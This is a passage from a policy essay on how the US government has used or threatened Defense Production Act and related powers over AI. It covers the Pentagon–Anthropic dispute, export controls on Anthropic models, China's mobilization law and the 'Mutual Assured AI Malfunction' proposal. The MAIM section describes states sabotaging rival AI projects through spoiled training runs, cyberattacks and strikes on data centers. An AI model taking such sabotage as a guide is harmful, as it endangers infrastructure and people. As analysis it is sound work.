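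The argument over the directive's adjectives had practical consequences. Arthur Flemming, who ran the Office of Defense Mobilization, oversaw the priorities system. He told the council that the directive would give the Pentagon's missile needs overriding priority in his office and that the defense secretary could get anything he required from it. The mathematician John von Neumann pointed out that everyone in the room understood what they meant, but that the exact words would matter more to people further down the line.

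Stassen won that point. The council kept the phrase "all practicable speed," but the version Eisenhower approved on September 13 says "maximum urgency," as the CIA's *Intercontinental Ballistic Missile (ICBM) and Intermediate Range Ballistic Missile (IRBM) Programs* (1960) shows. Eisenhower had already ruled out a crash program modeled on the Manhattan Project. Three months later he gave intermediate-range missiles the same top priority.

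Money was still limited despite the priority. In August 1957, two months before Sputnik, Eisenhower approved orders to stop producing extra Thor and Jupiter missiles, cut overtime, and lower the priority of the Titan, the second ICBM, but not that of the Atlas.

In January 1958, after Sputnik, Eisenhower expanded the list, giving the highest priority "above all others" to seven programs or groups of programs. The council noted that none of them ranked above the rest. They included the Titan again, the Polaris submarine missile, missile defense, and any satellite that the defense secretary considered important enough. Although the top priority was now shared, it was still far from collapsing as the A-1 rating had in 1941.

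Officials tried to protect the top rating, DX. NASA wanted it for Mercury, its program to put an astronaut into orbit, and for the large rocket that became the Saturn. McElroy first ordered a review of the whole DX category. *Brickbat Priority*, a chapter in a NASA history, reports that the review delayed preferential access to scarce materials, and money for extensive overtime, until well into 1959. Eisenhower had added Mercury to the DX list by May 1959.

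Apollo also had to wait for the highest national priority. Kennedy proposed the moon landing in May 1961, but the program didn't receive that priority until April 11, 1962, under *National Security Action Memorandum No. 144* (DocsTeach, 1962). In an account published by the NASA Office of Logic Design, a former NASA official recalls that Kennedy called the landing one of his two highest-priority "nondefense" projects. So by 1962 the government was giving its strongest purchasing preference, in peacetime, to a program the president didn't consider part of defense.

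These ratings are good evidence for the routine view at level 2, including for large orders. The missile programs cost billions of dollars a year, as did Apollo at its peak. But these programs mostly drew on aerospace firms that already depended on government contracts. Rocket engine suppliers had few commercial customers whose orders might be delayed, while a foundry that makes advanced AI chips has many.

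### How far a shock went without a war

The government imposed general price controls and broad rationing only in response to the fighting in Korea. A lack of legal authority can't explain the difference at level 4, because in 1957 Eisenhower had the DPA, a declared emergency, a frightened public and an expert panel urging him to do more. This is probably the best evidence from the period against the emergency view, but it depends heavily on one president, who distrusted controls and had private reasons to think the danger was exaggerated. Kennedy was more willing to spend and added about $6 billion to the military budget in 1961, but he didn't ration materials for the buildup either.

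The nuclear cases may understate what an AI lead would do, because nuclear weapons reduce the need for factories. A few hundred bombs could threaten a whole country, so a government that was ahead, or newly frightened, could get most of the protection it wanted from a small, specialized industry. If an AI lead produced designs for interceptors or drones that worked only in the hundreds of thousands, officials would need far more of the civilian economy. The American economy was also in recession when Eisenhower considered the Gaither report, so factories had more room for military orders than chip plants have today.

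The response to a rival's progress in AI may look most like the ICBM decision of 1955. A small group of officials concluded from intelligence reports that the Soviet Union was moving quickly, and the president gave one program priority with its suppliers. He did not announce an emergency or order civilian plants to convert, and few people outside the missile business would have noticed a change.

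## How the US government has used or threatened these powers over AI

The US government first used the DPA because of AI on October 30, 2023, when President Biden signed Executive Order 14110. The order told the Commerce Department to collect information from companies training very large AI models. This was a level 1 action. No president has publicly gone further with the act against an AI developer, although a defense secretary has threatened to.

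### The reporting rule of 2023

A company had to report if it was training, or planned to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. By Berg and Ho's figures, that is about five times what OpenAI used to train GPT-4. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10²³.

Companies also had to report any computing cluster that could in theory perform 10²⁰ operations a second, which takes roughly 50,000 to 100,000 H100 chips. At full utilization, such a cluster would reach 10²⁶ operations in about 12 days. At the 40 percent utilization that Berg and Ho assume, it would take about a month. These reports therefore let the government identify which companies could soon cross the training threshold, even if they hadn't started training.

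The reports covered training plans, protection against theft, who held the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do something dangerous. When the mandate took effect in January 2024, companies didn't yet have to run those tests to a common standard (Boak, 2024, *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act*).

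Biden relied on Title VII of the act, which lets the government demand information. His order presented the reports as a way to ensure that safe and reliable AI remained available, including for national defense. This stretched a power that Commerce had mostly used to ask manufacturers what they could produce. Ben Buchanan, Biden's special adviser on AI, told Boak that the government wanted "to know AI systems are safe before they're released to the public". Protecting the public from a product is a reasonable goal, but the DPA is mainly about getting products made.

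Republicans called the rule overreach, and their 2024 party platform promised to repeal the order. The rule's defenders could answer that the act covers critical infrastructure, which an AI able to break into a power grid's computers plainly bears on. No court decided the question. In September 2024, Commerce proposed a regulation that would have made the reports quarterly, and estimated that it would affect at most 15 companies. Commerce hadn't finalized it when President Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025.

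The requirement had lasted less than 15 months, and no company had to build, sell or delay anything because of it.

### Anthropic's two limits

The February 2026 dispute began with a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million, which Anthropic, the maker of the AI model Claude, won in July 2025. Anthropic had supplied American intelligence and defense agencies since 2024, and its terms for the military had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the events that followed.

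In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended them by arguing that Claude wasn't reliable enough to run lethal weapons by itself, and that existing law hadn't anticipated what AI could do with data about Americans. He also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon AI contract permit "any lawful use".

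Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said no supplier would hold a veto over the Pentagon. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon and its partners. He might instead use the DPA to declare Anthropic essential to national security and compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions.

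Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The next afternoon Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a phase-out of up to six months. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and said that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. He didn't use the DPA. Endrias and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Pentagon's Anthropic Designation Won't Survive First Contact with Legal System*, point out that the two threats were inconsistent, since the DPA threat made sense only if the military couldn't do without Claude, and the designation only if Claude was too dangerous to keep. They also cite a Wall Street Journal report that American forces used Anthropic's technology in strikes on Iran hours after Trump announced the ban.

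### What Title I could have compelled

The day after Hegseth met with Amodei, the law professor Alan Rozenshtein published an analysis of the threat, *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (2026). He wrote that what the Act allows depends on exactly what the Pentagon was demanding.

| Possible demand | Rozenshtein's assessment | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Serve the Pentagon before other customers, on the usual terms | Well established, and not in dispute | 2 |
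| Supply the same model without the two contractual limits | Contested, though the breadth of the allocation power arguably favors the government | 2 or 4 |
| Retrain the model to remove safeguards built in by training | Much harder to defend | Closest to 5 |

Rozenshtein thinks the second demand was the most likely. The government could argue that Claude without the limits is the same product, with the same weights, on different terms. It could also rely on the president's power to allocate services "upon such conditions" as he considers necessary. Anthropic could reply that its limits are part of the service, so the Pentagon was asking for something the company doesn't sell to anyone. Commerce's rules would let Anthropic refuse a buyer who rejected its regular terms, but Commerce could override the refusal.

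The dispute over terms raises the older question of whether the act can make a company supply a product it doesn't already make. James Baker, a former chief judge of the military's highest court, has written that some agencies believe it can, but he thinks Congress would have needed to say so clearly. The Supreme Court's February 2026 tariff ruling somewhat supports his view.

A retrained model looks much more like a new product. The government would have one textual argument, because the DPA's definition of services includes developing a critical technology item. Rozenshtein counters with the FBI's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. A magistrate judge in New York refused one request because Congress had chosen not to grant the power. The FBI was relying on a general law about court orders, so the Pentagon would have had a stronger case under the DPA.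 Forced retraining might also violate the First Amendment if a company's choices about how its model behaves count as speech, which courts haven't settled.

Anthropic would probably have obeyed a formal order under protest, since refusal can be a crime, and within days asked a judge to block it. Rozenshtein adds that Hegseth didn't need to win in court if the threat alone changed the company's mind. Anthropic didn't change its mind, and Hegseth dropped the threat within three days.

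### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had relied on two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts. It filed both cases on March 9.

The government's strongest argument was about reliability in combat. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, wrote that the military would be operating "a black box controlled by a hostile party", and that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during an operation. He also said Anthropic had suggested that officials could call it in real time to request exceptions to its limits, which would leave commanders waiting for a supplier's permission.

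Anthropic answered that it couldn't do what Michael feared, because once the Pentagon has installed a model, the company can't see the prompts, change the model or shut it down. The Pentagon also tests each new version before using it. The two limits existed only in the contract. In August, federal judge Rita Lin in San Francisco accepted this evidence, which the government hadn't rebutted, and ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim. She found that the government had punished the company for criticizing it and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. She struck down the designation under one of the two laws and blocked both Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors.

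In her ruling for the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Lin also counted the DPA threat against the government. She reasoned that officials who had just considered declaring Anthropic essential couldn't really have thought it a saboteur. On March 4, the day after Hegseth signed the formal designation, Michael had told Amodei in an email about the contract, "I think we are very close here."

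On September 25, the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation under the other law. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Hegseth had raised a sobering possibility, that overly constrained models might shut down and cause operations to fail (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). The majority also rejected the retaliation claim.

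The two laws define a supply-chain risk differently, which explains part of the disagreement. The law Lin considered refers to sabotage by "an adversary", while the other covers "any person". CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) reports that the majority read "manipulate" and "deny" as requiring no bad motive. CCIA, a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in court, warns that any contractor with limits in its terms could now count as a risk. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, thought Congress had meant covert, hostile acts.

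Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case. On November 20, Morse thought the court would probably agree, because it had reversed three major rulings of this kind since 2018 (Morse 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). Meanwhile, the Pentagon has been replacing Claude. Its chief technology officer said in September that about 90 percent of the classified AI work had moved elsewhere (Constantin 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*).

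### Terms of use, not output

The Pentagon already had Claude and wanted permission to use it in two more ways. An order granting everything it asked for would not have increased the production of chips, missiles or electricity, so the dispute is poor evidence that an AI lead would trigger a military buildup. It is better evidence that a defense secretary was willing to threaten an American AI company with Title I over a contract clause, with a three-day deadline and no publicly known emergency about AI.

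He could drop the threat because Anthropic had competitors. He told Amodei that the Pentagon had many other suppliers, and OpenAI announced a contract for classified work within a day of the ban. If only one company had a model good enough to design a working missile interceptor, the Pentagon would find it harder to do without that company, and an order under level 2 or 4 would look more attractive. The government is therefore probably less likely to use compulsion if several American labs share the lead than if only one holds it.

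The government also found a way to hurt Anthropic outside the six levels. Amazon and Google both supply Anthropic's computing and work for the Pentagon. If they had obeyed Hegseth's order to stop doing business with Anthropic, it would have lost the computers it needs to operate, whereas a DX order would only have made its other customers wait. Endrias and Rozenshtein compare the approach to the start of a partial nationalization. That seems too strong, because the government took nothing and Lin blocked the order, but a company deciding whether to resist a future demand would remember the order.

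According to Constantin, Trump signed a memorandum on purchasing policy in June 2026 that required suppliers to get the government's approval before disabling, degrading or modifying a model that troops depend on.

### Electricity, with AI among the reasons

On the day he revoked Biden's AI order, Trump declared a national energy emergency. He predicted that the energy shortage would worsen because of demand "to power the next generation of technology" and tied American innovation to a reliable grid, but he never mentioned artificial intelligence or data centers by name. He gave much more space to high prices, his predecessor's policies and hostile countries that use energy as a weapon. He also told agencies to recommend DPA action to him if they thought they needed it.

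He was more direct in speeches. The next day, announcing the Stargate data center project with OpenAI's chief executive and others, he said he would use emergency declarations to help the companies get electricity. Two days after that, he told the World Economic Forum in Davos that AI would require doubling the country's energy supply. AI was a motive, but it can't have been the only one, because the declaration's definition of energy leaves out wind and solar power. A president who only wanted as much electricity for data centers as soon as possible would probably have included them.

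The April 2026 determination on grid equipment, a level 3 measure, relied on this emergency. AI increases demand for transformers, but so do new houses, new factories and the replacement of old equipment. A transformer maker that takes the money doesn't have to supply data centers first, and the determination doesn't give the Pentagon a claim on any data center's computing. It supports a civilian AI boom at least as much as a military buildup.

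The executive order on electric grid reliability that Trump signed on April 8, 2025 connects AI more closely to compulsion. It opened by citing a surge in electricity demand and named AI data centers as one cause. It told the energy secretary to speed up his use of section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act, the authority behind the Campbell coal plant order a month later. AI was therefore an indirect reason for that level 5 order. But the administration also wanted to save coal plants for their own sake, and had said so in another order signed the same day.

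### Claude Mythos Preview

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at hacking that the company gave it only to selected organizations, to help them secure their software. The announcement was a capability shock because it showed that someone could now find and exploit software flaws much faster than before.

Anthropic had briefed senior officials before letting anyone outside the company use Mythos. Ten days after the announcement, Amodei met White House officials for what the company called productive discussions. According to news reports from around that time, which Lin cites in her ruling, the National Security Agency (NSA) and NASA were starting to use Mythos, and the White House budget office was writing rules to let other agencies use it. Meanwhile, the Pentagon was defending its designation of Anthropic in court. The government used no production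 power and didn't need one, since Anthropic was offering its help free of charge.

The stronger responses came in June. Early that month, Trump signed an executive order that let the government examine the most advanced models for security risks for up to a month before release. AP's *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) reported that companies could choose whether to take part. Biden had demanded some of the same information under the DPA, so on this point the government had moved from level 1 to below level 1.

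On June 12, the Commerce Department used national security export controls to bar Anthropic from giving foreigners access to two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026). Anthropic shut off both models for everyone. AP called the controls the government's most significant step yet to restrict access to advanced AI. Anthropic objected that the directive didn't specify the security concern, and the government didn't publish the directive, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes.

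This was real compulsion, and it came within days of Fable's general release. Unlike a wartime production power, which expands output, it reduced the use of an American product. Truman's government reacted somewhat similarly to its atomic monopoly in 1946, putting control of the technology ahead of expanding other industries. Officials who think they have a dangerous and valuable technology may first try to keep it from others, and export controls let them do that without building anything.

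### The cryptographic weaknesses

The second shock of 2026 came on December 5, when Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They withheld the details and saw no immediate threat to the public. The newer American standards, designed to resist quantum computers, were unaffected.

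The companies had told the US government first, so officials had some time to respond before the public knew. On December 2 the NSA urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" their switch to the newer standards. The Record reported that the government also briefed Britain's cybersecurity agency, which confirmed that the discovery was valid. No order to any manufacturer had become public by December 5.

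It is much too early to treat that as the government's final response. But officials have little reason to use production powers on this problem, because most of the repair is replacing software, which takes programmers and testing time. Some bank cards, satellites and specialized security devices may need new hardware. If that hardware runs short, the government could put a priority rating (level 2) on the items that military networks need. That order would be small compared with those for the missile programs of the 1950s.

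Both shocks fit Scott Alexander's prediction that hacking would frighten people first. They tested whether an alarming AI result would lead the government to use whatever powers it has. So far, it has turned to briefings, access and export controls. Neither shock gave officials a weapon design that they needed factories to build.

### What Washington reached for

The only DPA power the government has openly used because of AI itself is the level 1 demand for information, which the next president withdrew. Hegseth threatened to go to level 2 or 4, then chose a purchasing ban. For electricity, where AI was one of several reasons, the government used level 3 subsidies and gave individual power plants orders that were level 5 in form. It has not publicly allocated chips to a military project, seized a data center, or adopted the commission's proposed DX rating for AI.

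Level 2 is the hardest to judge, because rated orders rarely become public. Rozenshtein notes that the Pentagon regularly uses them to buy software and computing services. Some of its orders for AI servers may well have carried a DO rating for years. If so, a supplier has already moved a military order for AI equipment ahead of a civilian one, and hardly anyone outside the companies involved would know.

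## Whether being ahead would alarm the leader

Claude Mythos Preview and the cryptographic weaknesses both came from American companies, so officials had to worry about who might get the same abilities next, but not about an enemy that already had them. That may be partly why neither led officials to use production powers openly.

Fear of falling behind is a much more familiar reason to mobilize than being ahead. The United States dismantled its war economy while it alone had the atomic bomb, and raised spending after Sputnik. If the country had a comfortable lead in AI, a president would have trouble explaining to a cloud company why it must give up its chips.

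According to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), American policymakers had taken comfort in estimates that China was six to 12 months behind. Then, in July 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which beat the best public American models at coding the visible parts of websites. Within a week, according to the China analyst Samantha Hoffman's *Draft Law Would Exploit Tech for National Mobilization*, a White House adviser accused Moonshot of stealing capabilities from Anthropic, and the Treasury secretary threatened sanctions. In this small test, the apparent loss of the lead upset Washington, but neither response reached even level 1.

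### Reasons to build while ahead

A leader might still hurry if it expects to lose its lead. Political scientists have mostly studied this as a cause of war. James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) describes it as a problem of unenforceable promises.

Suppose two states are in a dispute over something worth 100. The leader would have a 70 percent chance of winning a war today, and each side's losses from fighting would be 10, so fighting now is worth 60 to the leader. In a year the rival will have caught up, and the leader's chance will be 30 percent. Fighting will then be worth only 20 to the leader, so the rival will need to offer only about 20 to avoid a war. The rival might promise today to leave the leader 60 forever, but nothing would force it to keep that promise once it was stronger.

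The leader can also build new arms factories. If they cost 5 and keep its chance of winning at 50 percent, it can insist on about 40 next year instead of 20. A war between the United States and China would be far more destructive for both than the war in this example, which makes attacking first a terrible option and building look better by comparison.

Dale Copeland argues in *The Origins of Major War* (2000) that major wars usually start when a dominant military power expects a steep decline. One of his main cases is Germany in 1914, which feared Russia's growth. Richard Ned Lebow was more skeptical in a 1984 article on whether states jump through "windows of opportunity". Germany passed up a better chance against Russia in 1905, just after Russia lost a war to Japan, and the United States passed up its own best chance between 1945 and 1949. Leaders apparently need to feel the decline coming,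 and in 1946 most American officials thought a Soviet bomb was years away.

For production, the argument depends on how long factories take to build. Suppose American firms have a design for a cheap missile interceptor eight months before Chinese firms do, and both countries need 24 months to build a factory. The United States will be the only producer for eight months. If China can build its factory in 18 months, that period shrinks to two months. If Washington then uses priority ratings and allocated transformers (levels 2 and 4) to cut its own construction time to 18 months, the period returns to eight months. This is probably the strongest argument for using the powers while ahead, but it applies only to a middling lead, because a few weeks is too short to exploit and ten years is long enough that there is no hurry.

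A leader might also want to make its advantage permanent. If it could build enough interceptors to stop most of a rival's missiles, the rival's later progress in AI might not matter much. The policy research organization RAND has modeled the race to AGI as a choice between the perceived benefits of moving first and the perceived risks. These perceptions matter because a government that doesn't believe in a lasting first-mover advantage has no reason to pursue one.

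A leading government that feared theft would mostly tighten security, but one that feared an attack on its data centers would need more equipment from factories. It would want spare transformers, backup generators and several smaller sites instead of one large one, and it could put priority ratings on all of that equipment.

### How anyone would know who is ahead

A president who asked in the summer of 2026 how far ahead the country was could have heard estimates from zero to about eight months. Axios put the lead at zero. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI (2026), tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and put it about eight months behind the frontier. Jack Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, reports in *Import AI 465* that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that the same model and another Chinese one, GLM-5.2, hacked about as well as closed models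 released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to 10 months through most of 2025.

A week after Kimi K3 came out, the two institutes published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They gave the model 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome, and it never took full control of the target. The best American models did so on an average of 20 of the 41. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, against 28.5 for the best American models. It finished the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, so it can still do harm. The institutes ran only a few tests, but the gap is large enough to show that China hadn't erased the American lead in hacking, which matters more to the military than building websites.

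All these comparisons use models that outsiders can test, and the leading labs have stronger ones. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, got unusual access to Anthropic to judge how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic blacked out most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Much of that evidence had several plausible readings, and researchers at both organizations were unsure how to combine it. If researchers with inside access are unsure how fast a company is moving, the National Security Council will struggle to judge it too, and Beijing would find it even harder unless it has spies in the lab.

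A company also has reasons to slant what it says about its lead. It may want investors to think the lead is large and regulators to think it's manageable. The government can demand the facts under the DPA at level 1, so a quiet demand for information may be the first sign that officials are taking a company's lead seriously.

Officials who agree on the size of the lead might still disagree about which lead matters. Williams (2026), in *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership*, warns that the American bet on the most capable models could be losing ground to cheaper models that anyone can download and run. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* describes Chinese developers as competing along other lines of progress, partly because of shortages and partly because Beijing wants them to. An official who shares this view could be alarmed even while the United States has the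 best model. But the natural response would be to get more companies to use American AI, which doesn't require production powers.

For weapons, the most convincing evidence would be a test. Intelligence agencies can use a better hacking model the day they get it, but most generals won't want 10,000 interceptors of a new design until one has hit a target.

### What China could do about an American lead

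China revised its National Defense Mobilization Law in August 2026, effective October 1. According to China Daily's *China revises defense mobilization law to boost security, modernize capabilities* (2026), the law defines mobilization to include responses to threats to "security and development interests" as well as to territory. An American AI lead combined with a chip embargo could plausibly fit that wording. The Institute for the Study of War (ISW), an American research group, notes that the law requires a "direct threat" but thinks Beijing could probably invoke it short of war. ISW (2026) expects the civilian AI and drone industries to be among the law's targets.

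Before the state orders mobilization, the duties are mostly to prepare. Article 9 of the April draft (NPC Observer, *National Defense Mobilization Law Draft Revision*, 2026) requires organizations and citizens to complete their preparations in peacetime and carry out assigned tasks once the state decides to mobilize. Hoffman points out that the draft also provides for checks on military supply chains and extends stockpiling and priority-supply duties to data and software. In American terms, these duties resemble levels 1 and 2. She concludes that the system treats a model such as Kimi K3 as something the state can mobilize.

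The state's powers are much greater after an order. Datenna (2026), a company that analyzes Chinese industry, lists telecommunications, network security, energy, chemicals and arms production among the sectors that must serve. Its list doesn't name AI developers, though many of them would fall under the rules on data and software. ISW treats the power to expropriate property, rather than only borrow it, as an expansion. But China Daily's *Law of the People's Republic of China on National Defense* (2020) shows that an older law already let the state "expropriate or requisition" property for mobilization. Expropriation is level 5, and China had that power long before Kimi K3.

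Starting a formal mobilization would still be a drastic step. Under the 2010 version of the law, the legislature's standing committee decides on mobilization and the president launches it (Library of Congress, 2010). Observers abroad would notice, and Beijing usually has quieter ways to direct industry, through state-owned firms, subsidies and party officials.

Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese industrial policy, told a House committee that Beijing's goal is to use AI in manufacturing, health care, research and government, rather than to build AGI. If he's right, China would probably respond to an American lead by putting AI into more factories and making more weapons, where it's already strong. ISW cites estimates that China makes about 70 percent of the world's civilian drones. An American official could then see both a lead in AI and a deficit in factories, and would find the deficit more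 frightening.

### Sabotage as deterrence

A rival that can't catch up might try to sabotage the leader's AI project. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google CEO Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang argue that any great power would threaten to do this if another approached superintelligence. The threat would start with covert operations that spoil training runs, then escalate to open cyberattacks and finally to bombing data centers. If every side expects this, none should rush to build superintelligence. They call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM.

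Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, compare Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) to mutually assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which each side can destroy the other even after being hit. The resemblance is limited because nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack, while MAIM requires a state to strike a project that hasn't hurt anyone yet, based on a guess about what it will become.

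That guess may be very poor. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that countries can't reliably watch each other's progress, and the disagreements over Kimi K3, a public model, support this. Wildeford also doubts the scheme in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) raises the problem that if companies learn to protect their projects from hackers and saboteurs, missiles are the only threat left.

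Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that states will be tempted to sabotage each other anyway, so it's better to turn that impulse into a stable system than to leave it alone. This is a fair defense of planning for sabotage, but it doesn't show that sabotage would deter anyone.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) gives reasons to doubt that a lead would provoke preventive war. Policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it's hard to imagine either the United States or China attacking a nuclear-armed rival over something that looks harmless. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) considers what happens if leaders do take superintelligence seriously. It argues that a belief strong enough to justify an American race would also give China a reason to fight, unless China didn't understand the stakes, didn't know about the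 project or thought it could still win. So if Washington rations chips because it believes AI would be decisive, Beijing may well believe this strongly enough to attack the data centers.

### How a rival's reaction could supply the threat

Suppose the Pentagon orders 10,000 AI-designed interceptors and puts a DX rating on the chips (level 2). American officials would consider the interceptors defensive. But China has far fewer nuclear warheads than the United States, and its generals would fear that Washington could strike first and then shoot down any surviving missiles China launched in response. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defenses partly because of this fear.

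China then stops exporting the magnets the interceptors need, and somebody disables the power supply to the new factory. The president now faces a real shortage and possibly an attack. The shortage helps him make the findings for level 4. If Chinese forces also gather near Taiwan, he can argue that war is imminent and use the level 5 power in Title 10. China's response alarms many people in Washington who weren't alarmed by the lead itself.

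Sabotage can make its victim try harder. After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Saddam Hussein put far more people and money into a secret nuclear weapons program. But covert sabotage, which is the most likely kind, is also the least likely to unite a country, because the damage looks like an ordinary failure, such as a software bug ruining a training run or an old transformer exploding. Cloud companies would keep asking for proof until the government could show them who did it.

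*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) examines how the United States could convince rivals that it wouldn't use a decisive lead against them. It finds that this is very hard if rivals are already sure that it would, and that the prospects are better if they are uncertain. A rush to build interceptors would remove much of that uncertainty, so a leader who understands the danger has a reason to keep orders small and quiet, or to avoid them.

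### Nineteen months at the pace of AI

The United States created the War Production Board in January 1942, about 19 months after France fell in June 1940. AI would change a great deal in that much time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report for METR that the "time horizon" of AI models is doubling about every 3.6 months. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete in half of its attempts, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person.

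At one doubling every 3.6 months, there would be about 5.3 doublings in 19 months, or growth of roughly 39 times. The best public models reached up to 27 hours on METR's newer tasks in November 2026. If the trend held, they would reach about 1,050 hours 19 months later, or around six months of full-time work. The older trend, which METR (2026) gave in January, was a doubling every six or seven months. At seven months per doubling, the models would reach only about one month of work.

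| Delay | Months | Growth if horizons double every 3.6 months | Growth if they double every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice to Congress for a large order under the Selective Service Act | 2 | 1.5 times | 1.2 times |
| China's lag, by CAISI's estimate | 8 | 5 times | 2 times |
| Biden's heat-pump determination to the first awards | 17 | 26 times | 5 times |
| Fall of France to the War Production Board | 19 | 39 times | 7 times |

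The eight-month row is the most useful. If CAISI's estimate is about right, a government that took 19 months to organize would still be setting up its production board long after China had matched the models that prompted the debate. The United States might have better models by then, but officials would be acting on a different lead from the one they had debated. To use production powers in time, a leader would have to rely on those it already has, mainly at levels 2 and 4.

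The doubling time seems fairly solid. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a blogger's reanalysis, varied how METR treats uncertain human task times, and the doubling time always changed by less than 10 percent. The horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

A time horizon doesn't measure military power. The tasks are mostly self-contained problems in software, machine learning and cybersecurity that a computer can grade, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. In METR's earlier work, horizons on visual computer tasks were 40 to 100 times shorter, and one 2025 model had a horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in a real kitchen. A 50 percent success rate is also too low for many military jobs, such as guiding an interceptor.

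The doublings are also not equal steps. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed 228 tasks and found that raising the time horizon from three minutes to 30 was much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold jumps. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, found that estimates based on METR's measure, at an 80 percent success rate, were 33 and 41 times too long when compared with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so moving from tidy tests to messy work could cancel out as much as 19 months of progress.

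Fast progress can also be a reason to wait. If AI will probably produce a much better interceptor in six months, a general may not want to spend billions on tooling for today's version. A government could instead start by buying what almost any design will need, such as explosives, rocket fuel, transformers and general-purpose machine tools. Those are ordinary industrial goods, and most of their makers would probably be happy to sell more under a long contract.

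## Who would have to agree and who would pay

Long contracts need funding. A presidential determination allows the use of DPA funding at level 3 but adds no money to the fund, and a company that fills a rated order at level 2 is still paid its usual price. Because Congress appropriates the money, it has some control over most of these powers, including some that a president can invoke alone.

Congress can also authorize spending long before it provides the money. In January 2021, worried about China and chip shortages, it authorized subsidies for American chip factories, but it didn't fund them until the CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022, 19 months later. That act included $39 billion for factories, about three times what the DPA has received since 2020. These subsidies were a level 3 type of measure, though not under the DPA, and Congress approved them without an attack on the United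 States.

### The money behind the DPA

Congress has provided at least $13.1 billion for the Defense Production Act since fiscal year 2020, including $11 billion in two pandemic relief laws, according to the Congressional Research Service. It added $600 million in a 2022 law on the war in Ukraine, $500 million in the Inflation Reduction Act and $1 billion in the July 2025 budget law, plus smaller sums in annual defense bills.

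The 2025 money shows how much spending depends on who controls the fund. In April 2026, the Department of War's *Defense Production Act Purchases* (2026) listed $900 million of that money for missiles and munitions and $100 million for critical chemicals. By late October, the Energy Department had announced plans for up to $742 million in energy projects, apparently from the same $1 billion. Roll Call reports that Republicans had fossil fuel projects in mind but left instructions out of the law to avoid breaking budget rules. If it was the same money, most of what the Pentagon had planned to spend on missiles and munitions went to energy without another vote in Congress.

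Agencies can't save much DPA money for an emergency either. The fund can carry over only $750 million in uncommitted money at the end of a fiscal year, not counting whatever Congress added that year, and the rest returns to the Treasury. If Congress put $30 billion into the fund, agencies would have to commit nearly all of it by the end of the following fiscal year or lose it, unless Congress exempted the money. In Schadlow's 2025 snapshot, agencies were committing money far more slowly than that.

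### What happened to the 2027 request

The Pentagon asked for about $30.4 billion in DPA money for fiscal year 2027, 23 times the 2026 total. Of that, $477 million was in the regular budget. The rest was part of a $350 billion package that the administration wanted Congress to pass through reconciliation, a budget procedure that needs only a simple majority in the Senate.

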